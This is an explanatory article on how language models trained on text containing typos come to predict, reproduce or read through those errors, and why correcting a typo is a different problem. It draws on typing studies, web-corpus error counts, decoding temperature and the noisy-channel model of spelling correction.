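# Do language models trained on text with typos learn to predict typos, and how does that differ from correcting them?

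## Typos in training text and what a model can do with them

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to pieces of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Developers train a model to predict an enormous collection of existing writing, including web pages, books, forum posts and computer code, which contains typos. A typo here means any unintended difference from the text the writer meant, such as a misspelling, a swapped letter or a wrongly scanned character. Chatbots seldom misspell words and usually cope with people who do, even though learning to predict text with its mistakes included seems likely to teach a model to make typos. Explaining this requires some terms and a rough idea of how many typos the training text contains.

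### How a model predicts text

Before a language model can process a sentence such as "The doctor will see you now", a tokenizer splits it into tokens, the units of text that the model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or a piece of a word. In training, the model receives the beginning of a text, called the context, and gives a probability to every possible next token. This is called next-token prediction. If the context is "The doctor will", a good model puts a lot of probability on "see", some on "be" and almost none on "purple".

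Training then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for one in a hundred. The average penalty over all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce it. This calculation doesn't take correct spelling into account, so if a page reads "The doctro will see you now", a model that gave some probability to "doctro" gets a lower penalty than a model that gave it none.

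A model with only this training is a base model. It only continues text, even when that text is a request to fix the spelling of a sentence. Post-training uses examples of good answers and reward to turn it into an assistant. Most people use only post-trained models, but most arguments about what prediction teaches apply primarily to base models.

A trained model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a separate rule picks one. Suppose the model gives 98% to a correct spelling and 2% to a misspelling, and each is a single token. Sampling at temperature 1 follows the learned probabilities, so the misspelling appears one time in 50. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1, so the misspelling appears about one time in 2,400. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so the misspelling never appears.

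*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) considers clean text in which each sentence independently receives a typo with some small probability. With a hundred sentences and a probability of 2%, a typical text has two typos, and only about 13% of texts have none. The single most probable text is still clean, because any particular typo is less likely than no typo. How small the probability has to be for this to hold depends on how often different clean texts can produce the same misspelled one. Clean output at a low temperature is therefore weak evidence about what a model has learned, since a model may accurately estimate how often people write "doctro" and still never write it.

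### Where the typos come from, and how many there are

Typing mistakes are one source of typos. For *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (2018), Dhakal, Feit and colleagues asked volunteers to copy fifteen sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. The 168,960 people in the final sample left an average of 1.17% of characters wrong, even though 6.3% of their key presses were deletions. In a subsample that the researchers examined more closely, the most common error was a wrong letter ("riad" for "road"), followed by a missing letter ("commitee") and an extra one ("string" for "sting"). On phones, *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) found an uncorrected error rate of 2.3% among 37,370 volunteers. The volunteers were trying to copy quickly and had little reason to reread, so these figures probably overstate the error rate in published text.

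Other typos come from not knowing the spelling, and some come from software. Shah and de Melo (2020) point out in *Correcting the Autocorrect* that automatic correction on phones can replace a typo with a valid but wrong word. Looking words up in a dictionary won't catch this kind of error, or one like "string" in place of "sting".

Scanning adds another kind of error. Optical character recognition, the software that turns a picture of a page into text, confuses similar shapes. Ringlstetter, Schulz and Mihov (2006), in *Orthographic Errors in Web Pages*, found thousands of web pages containing "frorn" for "from", a mistake a typist would be unlikely to make.

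The typo rate depends heavily on who wrote the text and whether anyone checked it. The best figures for ordinary websites come from *Grammatical Error Correction in Low Error Density Domains* (Flachs, Lacroix and colleagues, 2020), for which two trained annotators corrected random English paragraphs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many training collections draw on. The table compares their counts of spelling errors with older ones from Ringlstetter and colleagues, converted to the same scale.

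| Text | Errors per 10,000 words | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Websites under .gov, .edu and similar | 2.4 | Flachs and colleagues |
| Websites under .com, .org and similar | 3.8 | Flachs and colleagues |
| Web pages, cleanest 80% | 6.7 | Ringlstetter and colleagues |
| Web pages, all | 24.7 | Ringlstetter and colleagues |
| Yahoo Answers posts | 68.0 | Flachs and colleagues |
| Chat pages, guest books, mailing lists | 69.0 | Ringlstetter and colleagues |
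| Exam essays by learners of English | 107.8 | Flachs and colleagues |

The two sets of counts are not strictly comparable. Flachs and colleagues first removed menus, incomplete sentences and other unwanted text, and they counted punctuation marks as words. Ringlstetter and colleagues counted errors automatically by looking up each word in a large list of garbled words. That list contained only 62% of the errors in a hand-checked sample, and after allowing for false alarms, they estimated the true number at about 1.3 to 1.4 times their count. Model developers also filter web text, so the low rates in the first two rows of the table, one misspelling in a few thousand words, are probably the better guide to the ordinary web pages in a training collection.

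Scanned books and newspapers contain many more errors. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) assembled 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, nearly all of it scanned, and trained small base models on it without correcting the errors. Automatic checks put the share of corrupted words at 1.57%, about forty times the rate on the .com and .org sites. Kocur also tried to correct twenty passages by hand. In eleven of them, 0.68% of the characters were wrong. The other nine were too damaged to recover the original wording, for instance where the software had interleaved two columns line by line. *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes an open training collection containing much digitized print, includes a small model that marks individual tokens likely to be scanning errors.

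Typos cluster by page and by word, which an average rate doesn't show. Most web pages have almost no typos and a few with many raise the average, so a page with one typo is more likely than most to contain another. Certain words also attract the same misspelling repeatedly. Ringlstetter and colleagues found 57 million Google hits for "receive" and 1.26 million for "recieve", but 10.5 million for "millennium" and 2.54 million for "millenium". Keyboard slips are spread over many more spellings. The same researchers counted about sixteen plausible slips for each letter of a word, so "doctro" is one of roughly a hundred ways to mistype "doctor". A model could therefore learn "millenium" almost as it learns a word, whereas any particular keyboard slip will be rare wherever it could occur.

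Typos also reach a model after training, in the text people give it. *PromptSet* (2024) examined language-model prompts that programmers had written into their software. A spelling checker flagged 16,989 likely errors, and a hand check suggested that a third or slightly more were real. By extrapolation, about one prompt in eight contained a typo.

### What a typo does to the tokens

A misspelling that looks similar to the correct word to a human reader can produce entirely different tokens. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of mBERT, a multilingual model whose tokenizer keeps "doctor" as one token but splits "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". In *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), "young" is a single token, but "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg". What a model has learned about the token "doctor" is not attached to "doc" or "tro", so the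 model has to recover the connection from the pieces and the context.

For output, the split means that a misspelling often takes more than one unlikely choice. To write "doctro" after "The", a model with this tokenizer would have to produce "doc" where "doctor" was available, and then "tro". If the first choice had a probability of one in a thousand and the second one in twenty, the typo would appear once in 20,000 tries. (These numbers are only for illustration.)

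Changing characters disturbs the token sequence much more than changing whole words. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) compared the two across five tokenizers, both at a noise level of 0.1, and counted the token edits separating the altered text from the original. Relative to the original's length, the count was about 0.1 for word changes and 0.66 to 0.86 for character changes, or roughly six to ten times as high. Some of that gap is presumably arithmetic, since altering a tenth of the characters in a text affects well over a tenth of its words. *TokSuite* found that typos tend to harm tokenizers with whole-word tokens more than those that use smaller pieces, where one wrong letter leaves more of the segmentation intact.

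A typo thus gives a model both wrong letters and unfamiliar tokens. The effect of unfamiliar tokens can be studied separately by splitting correctly spelled text in an unusual way. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) did this by feeding models their instructions one character per token. The base models failed to produce coherent continuations, though their output sometimes reflected the content of the instruction. Models that had been through at least the first stage of post-training could handle the input. Splitting a whole instruction into characters is a much bigger change than splitting one word in an otherwise normal sentence, so this result does not show that base models fail on ordinary typos. It is a reason to check whether any result about typos came from a base model or a post-trained one.

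### Four behaviours

People who ask whether a model has "learned typos" may have any of four behaviours in mind.

One thing a model can do is write typos unprompted. Given a clean context, such as the single word "The", it continues "doctro will see you now." This is the plainest case of reproducing an error, and the natural test is to compare the typo rate in the output, at a stated temperature, with the rate in the training text. Kocur's Polish models offer a parallel. Printers of the period spelled "commission" as either "komisya" or "komisja", and similar words varied in the same way. After neutral openings, the largest model used the newer form in 27% of cases, against 33% in comparable text that Kocur had kept out of training, a difference well within the margin of error. Neither form is a typo, but the result shows that a base model's spelling can follow the proportions in its training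 text.

A model can also write more errors after it sees one. For example, it might continue "The doctro" with "wil see yuo now." The effect is measured by how much the error rate rises above the rate after a clean context. Context strongly affected spelling in Kocur's models. After four passages that used only the older spelling, the largest model's share of the newer form fell from 27% to 3%. Typos may have a weaker effect. A newspaper generally kept to one spelling, so a few examples make the next spelling almost certain, whereas a writer who types "doctro" once will still get most words right.

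A model can also read through an error without predicting or correcting it. Given "The doctro", it continues "will see you now", just as it would after "The doctor". The typo stays in the text, and the model may never output the word "doctor". An assistant that correctly answers a misspelled question is also reading through the error.

Correcting an error means replacing it with the text the writer intended. Given "The doctro will see you now", the model returns "The doctor will see you now." It has to identify the intended word and leave correct words alone, which is hard when errors are rare. Flachs and colleagues tested two systems built to correct grammar and spelling. On learners' exam essays, 55% of the better system's edits were right, compared with 21% on the .com and .org websites, where there was much less to fix.

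A model may do any of these without the others. Under greedy decoding, a base model might never write "doctro" after correctly spelled text and might continue sensibly when a person has typed it, but still be useless as a proofreader because it only continues text. An assistant sampled at temperature 1 might occasionally produce a typo that it would fix if asked. Two of the behaviours can also occur in the same output. A model that continues "The doctro" with "wil see you now" has interpreted one typo correctly and added another. A high score on misspelled exam questions shows that typos in a request need not spoil the answer, but not whether the model's own spelling gets worse after a careless prompt, or whether it will reproduce a misspelled name in a quotation unchanged.

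## What training to predict text implies about typos

A model minimizes its loss on text with typos by giving each typo the probability with which people make it. This follows from the definition of cross-entropy and applies to any mistake in the training text. How many typos the model writes also depends on the method used to pick tokens from its probabilities and on how close training comes to the minimum loss.

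### Where the loss is lowest

Suppose writers misspell a certain word 2% of the time, always in the same way, and nothing in the context shows who will do it. If a model gives the misspelling a probability of q and the correct spelling 1 − q, its average loss on this word is

−0.02 ln q − 0.98 ln(1 − q).

Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. At q = 0.02, the average loss is about 0.098 nats. A model that assigns the misspelling almost no probability, with q = 0.0001, has a slightly lower loss when the writer spells the word correctly, but its loss on each misspelling is 9.2 nats, which brings its average to about 0.184. Overestimating the probability of the misspelling also raises the average loss, to about 0.251 nats at q = 0.2.

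Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.02/q = 0.98/(1 − q), whose only solution is q = 0.02, so the minimum is exactly there. The same holds for any number of possible tokens, because the expected loss is the sum of the data's entropy, which is the same for every model, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from those of the data. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical and positive otherwise. In the example, the entropy is 0.098 nats, which is the loss at the minimum. The nearly certain model's loss is 0.086 nats higher because its probabilities don't match the data.

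A model that has not reached the minimum loss should still get the overall rate of typos about right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) show what happens to the loss when a model's probabilities for a set of texts are all multiplied by one factor and the rest are rescaled. The slope of the loss with respect to this factor is the difference between the share of probability the model gives the set and the set's share of the data. Their set contains the texts to which the model gives more than a certain probability, but the calculation works for any set, including all texts with a typo. If a model writes typos too rarely, making all texts with typos more probable would reduce its loss, so training should push it in that direction. This assumes that the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which requires distinguishing typos from other rare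 strings such as foreign names.

Training to predict text only weakly pushes a model to predict typos accurately, because typos are rare. On the .com and .org pages that Flachs and colleagues checked, 3.8 words in 10,000 had a spelling error. If a model gave typos a tenth of their true probability, its average loss would rise by only about 0.0005 nats per word. By comparison, a model that gives the correct next word a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 nats on that word. A small model can probably reduce its loss more by learning many other things before it learns how often typos occur.

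Real models follow the frequencies in their training text closely. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, or saved stages of training, on over 110,000 tokens of English. Three simple quantities explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' word-level behaviour: the frequency of the word, how often it follows the few words before it, and how similar its meaning is to the context. This makes the ideal model a reasonable starting point. The result is only weak evidence about typos, since a model could give every misspelling far too low a probability and the variance over ordinary English would hardly change. A more direct check is to train models on text with a known rate of errors.

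### What one typo says about the next word

To reach the lowest loss, a model needs the right probabilities in each context as well as on average. Some writers make many more typos than others, so typos in the context should affect the probability the model gives to further typos.

Suppose 80% of writers misspell 0.2% of their words, the other 20% are careless and misspell 4%, and each writer's errors are independent from word to word. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 0.2% + 0.2 × 4% = 0.96%. If the first word of a text contains a typo, the probability that the writer is careless is 0.8%/0.96%, or about 0.83. The error rate for the next word is then 0.83 × 4% + 0.17 × 0.2%, or about 3.4%, which is three and a half times the overall rate. The same method gives the error rate in other contexts.

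| Text so far | Probability that the writer is careless | Error rate for the next word |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 0.96% |
| One typo | 83% | 3.4% |
| Two typos | 99% | 4.0% |
| 100 correct words | 0.5% | 0.22% |
| 100 correct words, then one typo | 9% | 0.55% |

A first typo raises the expected error rate only because it is evidence about who is writing, since none of these writers makes a second typo because of the first. So a perfect predictor would write more typos after seeing one, even if it had worked out what the writer meant. A long stretch of correct text lowers the expected rate to nearly that of the careful writers, and a typo after it raises the rate much less than a typo at the start would. Someone sampling from a base model could therefore get cleaner text by giving it a context without typos.

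Even after two typos, the next word is correct 96% of the time, so greedy decoding would continue the careless writer's text without typos. A test that uses only greedy decoding could therefore miss the effect.

The type of typo is informative too. "Frorn" in place of "from" suggests a scanned page, where other similar-looking letters are likely to be confused, while "doctro" suggests a hurried typist. That typist will most likely write "doctor" next time, but a writer who has written "millenium" may well think it is spelled that way and, if so, will repeat it. An ideal model should distinguish these cases, and after seeing "millenium" it might give that spelling more probability than "millennium" for the rest of the text.

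### Sampled text and the likeliest text

Suppose a model has learned perfectly from text that has typos in 1% of words, and the typos are independent. A sample of 1,000 words at temperature 1 will contain about ten typos, and the chance of none is 0.99^1,000, or one in 23,000. The single most probable text can still be free of typos, as in the earlier example of sentences with occasional typos.

To see how both can be true, suppose that each word has a hundred equally likely misspellings. The clean version of a 1,000-word text is then 9,900 times as probable as any particular version with one typo. But there are 100,000 such versions, and together they are about ten times as probable as the clean one. *Making the Most of your Model*, Davis Yoshida's doctoral thesis, gives the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but there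 is a 97% chance of getting between 50 and 70 heads.

Yoshida proposes judging a method of choosing text by what it would produce from a perfect model of the training text. Sampling from such a model reproduces typos at their usual rate, so typos in a sample don't by themselves show that anything went wrong in training. Yoshida notes that drawing several samples and keeping the one most similar to the others might reduce the number of errors, but that in long texts every sample will contain some. At a rate of one clean text in 23,000, it would take 23,000 samples on average to get a clean one.

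Searching for the most probable text removes scattered typos but is vulnerable to a different kind of noise. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, compare the two methods (MAP is a statistical term for picking the single most probable output). One of their examples is a collection of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one-in-ten chance of a spelling error. A sampled story has ten errors on average and is clean about once in 37,000 tries, while the most probable story is clean. (The paper gives the chance of a clean sample as 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is actually the chance that all hundred words are wrong.)

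Their other example is noise with little variety, where some of the training examples are one of ten fixed bad outputs, all equally common. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a bad output becomes the most probable one only when bad outputs make up more than a third of the examples. But a scientific paper might have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each so improbable that a bad output becomes the most probable one once bad outputs make up more than about 8 × 10⁻³⁰ of the examples. Just above that threshold, someone sampling from the model would practically never see a bad output, but a search for the most probable text would always return one.

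Real training collections contain noise of this kind. Europarl, a collection of translated European Parliament proceedings, has 1.9 million pairs of German and English texts, and according to Yoshida's thesis, the English text is empty in about 0.39% of them. If a translation involves more than eight yes-or-no choices, an empty text at this rate is more probable than any single good translation. Yoshida and colleagues also searched for several models' most probable responses to 1,000 instructions. For LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. For Alpaca and Guanaco, assistants that other researchers built from LLaMA models, the figures were 16% and 7.7%. These results don't prove that noise in the data is the cause, because poor training could also produce empty responses. But they fit that explanation, since open-ended requests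 tended to produce empty responses and questions with a single answer didn't.

Unlike this noise, keyboard slips are common in total but almost never the same twice, so they appear in samples but not in the most probable text. A nonsense phrase that people copy from one document to another behaves more like the empty translations. Greedy decoding is less exposed to such noise than a full search because it compares only candidates for the next token. It will not end the text immediately, at a probability of 0.39%, when some first word is more probable, however improbable the complete translation is.

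### Errors that survive a low temperature

People usually sample from language models in ways that avoid unlikely tokens. They lower the temperature, or use top-k or top-p sampling, which discard all but the most probable tokens. Yoshida and colleagues say these methods largely solve the problem of scattered noise.

*Transcendence* (2024) explains why by describing a low temperature as a vote among the people who wrote the training text. If every writer is equally likely to have produced a given context, the model with the lowest loss averages the writers' probabilities. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues prove in the paper that at temperature 1 such a model can't do better than its best writer. As the temperature falls, the model increasingly chooses the output with the most support, so mistakes that different writers make in different places are outvoted. This works even with a single writer who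 knows the right answer but sometimes picks an output at random, much like someone making keyboard slips.

Researchers tested the idea on chess, where a bad move is the equivalent of a typo. They trained models with 50 million parameters to predict moves in online games by players rated below a certain cutoff. The models with cutoffs of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500 at a temperature of 0.001, but they surpassed their players only at low temperatures. A model with a cutoff of 1500 didn't surpass its players, which the researchers connect to a lack of diversity in its data. Sampling at a low temperature works like taking a vote among the players, so it can't correct a mistake they all make.

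*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) states that a low temperature removes errors as long as the errors of different writers are uncorrelated. Many misspellings are correlated. For instance, the web counts of Ringlstetter and colleagues imply that people write "millenium" instead of "millennium" about 20% of the time. The next table shows what a model that had learned such rates would write if each spelling were one token.

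| Writers who use the misspelling | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 0.04% | Never |
| 20% | 20% | 6% | Never |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | Always |

In the last row, lowering the temperature makes the output worse. A low temperature favours the most common spelling in the context, whether or not it is correct. A misspelling can be the most common form when the writer has already used it several times in the text, or when most writers get a foreign name wrong. But if the misspellings vary, the correct spelling can be the most common without being the majority. If 40% of writers spell a word correctly and six misspellings account for 10% each, greedy decoding produces the correct spelling even though most samples are misspelled.

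The errors in low-temperature output should therefore be mainly the conventional ones. A reader is less likely to notice these than a keyboard slip, and comparing several outputs won't reveal them if the model makes the same mistake every time.

### Predicting errors and imitating them

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, disputes the view that a language model only imitates the people whose text it learns from, mistakes included, and so can't become more capable than they are. (GPT is OpenAI's series of language models.) In his view, training teaches a model to predict human errors, which is a different and harder task than making them. You can make a mistake without knowing anything about it, but predicting which mistake you will make requires knowing you very well. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who reproduces your errors when she plays you, which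 doesn't show that she is as error-prone as you are.

A typist produces "doctro" by hitting two keys in the wrong order. To give "doctro" the right probability, a model has to estimate how likely "doctor" is to come next and how often people swap those letters. A model that predicts typos well must have learned a lot about correct spelling, so its typos are not a sign that it doesn't know the word.

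Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that predicting text can require more than human ability, but argued that you can infer very little about what a trained system will do from an ideal loss. A real model has limited resources and has to use them where they reduce the loss most, so predicting a particular person's mistakes would often be a waste. Kulveit divided mistakes roughly into systematic and random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic mistake is often to go through the process that produced it, which makes the predictor more like an imitator. Kulveit compared a mind that could predict random mistakes to one that could predict lottery numbers.

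If "doctor" had a hundred equally likely keyboard slips, then at the error rate of the .com and .org pages, "doctro" would appear about once for every 260,000 appearances of "doctor". The training text will contain very few examples for most words, so to predict slips well, a model would need a general rule about swapped letters that it could apply across many different tokens. Learning such a rule would reduce the loss only slightly. Even the best prediction gives a slip only a small probability, unless the context gives information about the typist. For "millenium", the model can simply learn how often the spelling occurs.

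Paul Christiano, who helped develop methods for training models on human feedback, made a related point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption. A program that wins a third of its games has only guessed, and we learn nothing interesting about it from the difficulty of perfect play. Similarly, a perfect predictor would know every typist's habits, but that doesn't show that any existing model does.

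In a later comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one commenter replied that the lowest possible loss was irrelevant, because they read the post as claiming that training still rewards improvement once a model predicts text as well as a human could. The critic accepted this general claim, and their only remaining objection was to the step in which the post compares the difficulty of the two tasks.

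For typos, the claim about incentives is the one that matters, and I see no good objection to it in these replies.

Training pushes a model's probabilities for typos towards their true rates, but we can't infer from the ideal loss how close a given model gets to those rates. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) put more weight on the training task than Kulveit does. In *Embers of autoregression*, they argue that understanding large language models requires considering what developers trained them to do, which is to predict the next word of Internet text.

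### Spelling, birthdays and clean training text

In a well-known analysis, Kalai and colleagues use spelling as an example of something models get right. This seems to conflict with the loss argument, but they assume that the training text contains no errors and ask which errors a base model will make anyway.

Their method is to connect writing with a yes-or-no problem. Take a text that is equally likely to be a valid example from the training data or a randomly chosen error, and decide which it is. A language model can answer by checking whether it gives the text a probability above a threshold, namely one divided by the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that the model's rate of errors when it writes is at least

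2 × (its error rate on the yes-or-no problem) − (number of valid texts ÷ number of possible errors) − (miscalibration).

Miscalibration here is the difference, described earlier, between the total probability of the texts above the threshold under the model and their total probability in the data. Cross-entropy training tends to make this difference small. The middle term is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.

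Kalai and colleagues give "Greetings. How can I help?" as a valid example and "Greatings. How kan eye help?" as the matching error. With enough text, a model can learn the spelling patterns that separate the two, so it makes few mistakes on the yes-or-no problem and the minimum error rate is close to zero. Birthdays have no such pattern. If the training text never mentions a person's birthday, the model can only guess among 365 dates. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* had already derived a similar estimate, also for training text without errors.

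A minimum near zero means that this argument doesn't rule out good spelling, but it doesn't prove that a model will spell well. The reason to expect good spelling is that spelling is regular and training text contains a lot of it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, makes the stronger claim that spelling errors disappear as models get larger, because spelling follows consistent patterns.

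A base model that perfectly predicted text with typos would, at temperature 1, misspell words as often as the text's writers did. Better training should therefore bring the error rate towards the rate in the data, which is zero only if the text has no typos. For text like the .com and .org pages, this would be about one misspelling in 2,600 words. A small model may misspell "receive" because it hasn't learned the word properly. More training fixes that, and also gives the model a more accurate estimate of how often people write "recieve".

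Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) write in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that autocomplete should produce correct spelling "with ideal training data". With imperfect data, they say, one may expect a higher rate of hallucination, meaning plausible falsehoods. The 2025 paper discusses this under the heading "garbage in, garbage out" and notes that base models can replicate factual errors from their training text, but it does not analyze this formally. Neither paper calculates how imperfect data affects spelling, so the figure of one in 2,600 comes only from the loss argument.

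Some spellings, like birthdays, can't be inferred from a general rule. The sound of a rare surname may not show whether it has one "l" or two, so a model that has seen the name once has only that example to go on. If that example contains a typo, a low temperature won't help, because the model has seen no correct examples to favor instead. Readers therefore have the most reason to doubt a model's spelling of rare names of people, places and drugs, even if the rest of its text is flawless.

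These predictions apply to base models. Post-training doesn't necessarily preserve the frequencies of the training text. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI comparison in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy closely before reinforcement learning and less closely afterwards. If post-training rewards cleanly written answers, it should make typos rarer than they were in the training text, even at temperature 1. A chatbot that always writes "receive" may have started as a base model whose probabilities accurately reflected how often people misspell the word.

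## Why correcting a typo is a different problem from predicting one

A program that corrects typos has to work out what the writer meant and decide whether to change what they wrote. Predicting text requires neither, although both tasks use much of the same knowledge. A theory of spelling correction from about 1990 illustrates the difference.

### The noisy channel

The Unix operating system had a program that listed the unfamiliar words in a document but didn't suggest replacements. Kernighan, Church and Gale (1990), in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model*, describe a second program that ranks possible corrections for each of these words. They assume that the typist knows which word they want and that noise changes some letters on the way to the keyboard. If x is the typed text and w is a text the writer may have intended, Bayes' rule gives

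P(w | x) = P(w) × P(x | w) ÷ P(x).

By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer meant w, given that they typed x, is P(w | x) = P(w) × P(x | w) / P(x). P(w) is the prior, the probability that a writer intends w before we see what they typed. P(x | w) is the error model, the probability that a writer who intends w will type x. Since P(x) is the same for every candidate, the best correction is the w with the largest P(w) × P(x | w).

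The program took its priors from word counts in 44 million words of Associated Press news. For its error model, it counted how often typists drop, add, replace or swap particular letters. This required no hand-labeled typos, because the program started by treating all such slips as equally likely, corrected the misspellings in the news text, recounted the slips from its own corrections and repeated the process. It considered only words one slip away from the typo. According to *LipSpell* (2026), Damerau established in 1964 that single slips account for more than 80% of typing errors.

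Kernighan and colleagues tested the program on 332 misspellings that had two possible corrections and a clear majority among three human judges. Its choice matched the majority's 87% of the time, compared with 80% without the prior and 77% without the error model.

The prior ignored the surrounding words, so the program sometimes chose the wrong correction. For "stellar and versatile acress whose combination of sass and glamour", it ranked "acres" above "actress". Church and Gale (1991), in *Probability scoring for spelling correction*, improved the results by taking neighbouring words into account. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel*, work through the same example with newer word counts. They find "actress" and "across" equally likely after "versatile". The word after the typo, "whose", decides between them because it is more than 150 times as likely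 after "actress" as after "across".

The method also applies to typos that happen to be words. Suppose someone types "a letter form my sister". Judging only by the words "a letter", let the prior be 0.3 for "from" and 0.0001 for "form". Someone who means "from" types "form" with a probability of 0.001, and someone who means "form" types it correctly with a probability of 0.995. (All these numbers are only for illustration.) The two products are

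- "from": 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.0003
- "form": 0.0001 × 0.995 = 0.0000995

If there are no other candidates, the probability that the writer meant "from" is 0.0003 ÷ 0.0003995, or about 0.75. This probability depends on the context and the typist.

| Situation | Prior for "from" | Prior for "form" | Chance of typing "form" for "from" | Probability that the writer meant "from" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary letter | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.75 |
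| Ordinary letter, careful typist | 0.3 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.23 |
| Article about type design | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.23 |
| After "Please fill in the" | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.001 | Almost 0 |

In the article about type design, "a letter form my sister drew" would make sense. Before the writer types the word after "letter", "from" is still 300 times as likely as "form", so it is the better prediction. But if the writer then types "form", they probably meant it, and a corrector should leave it alone.

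### Two questions about the same sentence

A model trained to predict text has to estimate P(x), which is the sum of P(w) × P(x | w) over everything the writer might have meant. In the ordinary letter, an ideal predictor would give "form" a probability of about 0.0004 after "a letter", and three quarters of that would come from people who meant "from". Only a corrector has to decide what this particular writer meant, and it can ignore P(x) because P(x) is the same for every candidate.

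The intended word matters to a predictor because it affects what comes next. Suppose the text says "form" and the next word is "my", which has a probability of 0.05 if the writer meant "from" and 0.001 if they meant "form". A model that takes "form" literally has a loss of 6.9 nats on "my". If the model instead gives "from" a probability of 0.75 and "form" 0.25, it predicts "my" with probability 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.001, or about 0.038, and its loss is 3.3 nats.

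If recognizing the intended word behind each typo on the .com and .org pages saved a similar amount on just one later word, it would reduce the average loss by about 0.0014 nats per word. That is nearly three times the 0.0005 nats per word a model would lose by giving typos a tenth of their true probability. The exact ratio depends on invented numbers, but a typo can affect the prediction of many later words, so training probably does more to teach a model to recognize intended words than to produce typos.

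Predicting the training text doesn't require the model to correct typos. If a writer types "a letter form my" instead of "a letter from my" and doesn't notice the mistake, the word after "form" is "my". A model that predicted "from" there, as a repair, would have a higher loss. If someone later quotes the sentence exactly, the quotation will also contain "form", so the best prediction will be "form".

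The order of the text also matters. A model predicting the word after "versatile" can't use "whose", which comes later. By the time "whose" shows that the writer meant "actress", "acress" is already in the context, and next-token prediction has no step for going back to change it. A model asked to rewrite the complete sentence can read "whose" before it writes anything.

Even so, a base model has most of what a corrector needs. Zhou, Li and colleagues showed this for Chinese in *A Simple yet Effective Training-free Prompt-free Approach to Chinese Spelling Correction* (2024). Chinese typists often pick a wrong character with the right pronunciation. The researchers used a base model's next-token probabilities as the prior and never gave the model the sentence to correct. To keep the output close to that sentence, they used a separate error model made up of five probabilities, such as 0.962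 for typing the intended character and 0.023 for typing another with the same pronunciation. They then searched for the output with the best combined score.

On official documents, this method scored 92 out of 100 with the 13-billion-parameter model Baichuan2, on a measure that counts both missed typos and wrong changes. GPT-4 scored 73 when asked for corrections and given ten examples, and a corrector trained on 34 million artificial pairs scored 67. The method's lead over the trained corrector was smaller on novels and on text by learners of Chinese. The base model learned the relevant Chinese from prediction alone, and the researchers supplied the error model and the search. *Mixture of Small and Large Models for Chinese Spelling Check* (2025) replaces the simple error model with a small model trained for correction.

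The prior in the formula is the probability of what people mean to write. A language model only approximates it, because the model learns the probability of what people actually write, typos included. Wilcox-O'Hearn (2014), in *Detection is the central problem in real-word spelling correction*, gives an example from a model that predicted each word from the two before it. Its training text, taken from Wikipedia, contained the phrase "subject matter wast influenced by", so the model gave "matter wast influenced" a higher probability than the correct version.

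Common misspellings make this problem worse. Suppose a model has learned that people write "millenium" 20% of the time and "millennium" 80% of the time. Suppose also that the error model gives a probability of 0.01 to dropping the second "n" from "millennium" and 0.995 to typing "millenium" when that is the intended word. Leaving "millenium" alone then scores 0.2 × 0.995 = 0.199 and correcting it scores 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008, so the corrector would keep the misspelling. To fix it, the corrector needs other information, such as a dictionary or examples of people correcting the word.

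### When to leave a word alone

Zhou and colleagues found that their method sometimes "corrected" text that was already right. In their example, someone wants to go to Suzhou in Anhui province. The name of a much more famous city, in Jiangsu province, sounds almost the same but has a different first character. The language model gave the famous city's name a probability of 0.0039 and the typed name 0.000003, a ratio of 1,300 to 1. If the error model treats the two characters as having the same pronunciation, it favours the typed name by only about 42 to 1, so the method replaces the correct name with the famous city's.

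The mistake arises partly because this error model assumes that nearly 4% of characters are wrong. If it assumed that writers confused these two characters only once in 10,000 times, the same calculation would keep the original name. Zhou and colleagues instead gave the error model more weight wherever the language model's prediction of the next token was uncertain. This favours the original text, because the error model always gives an unchanged character the highest probability.

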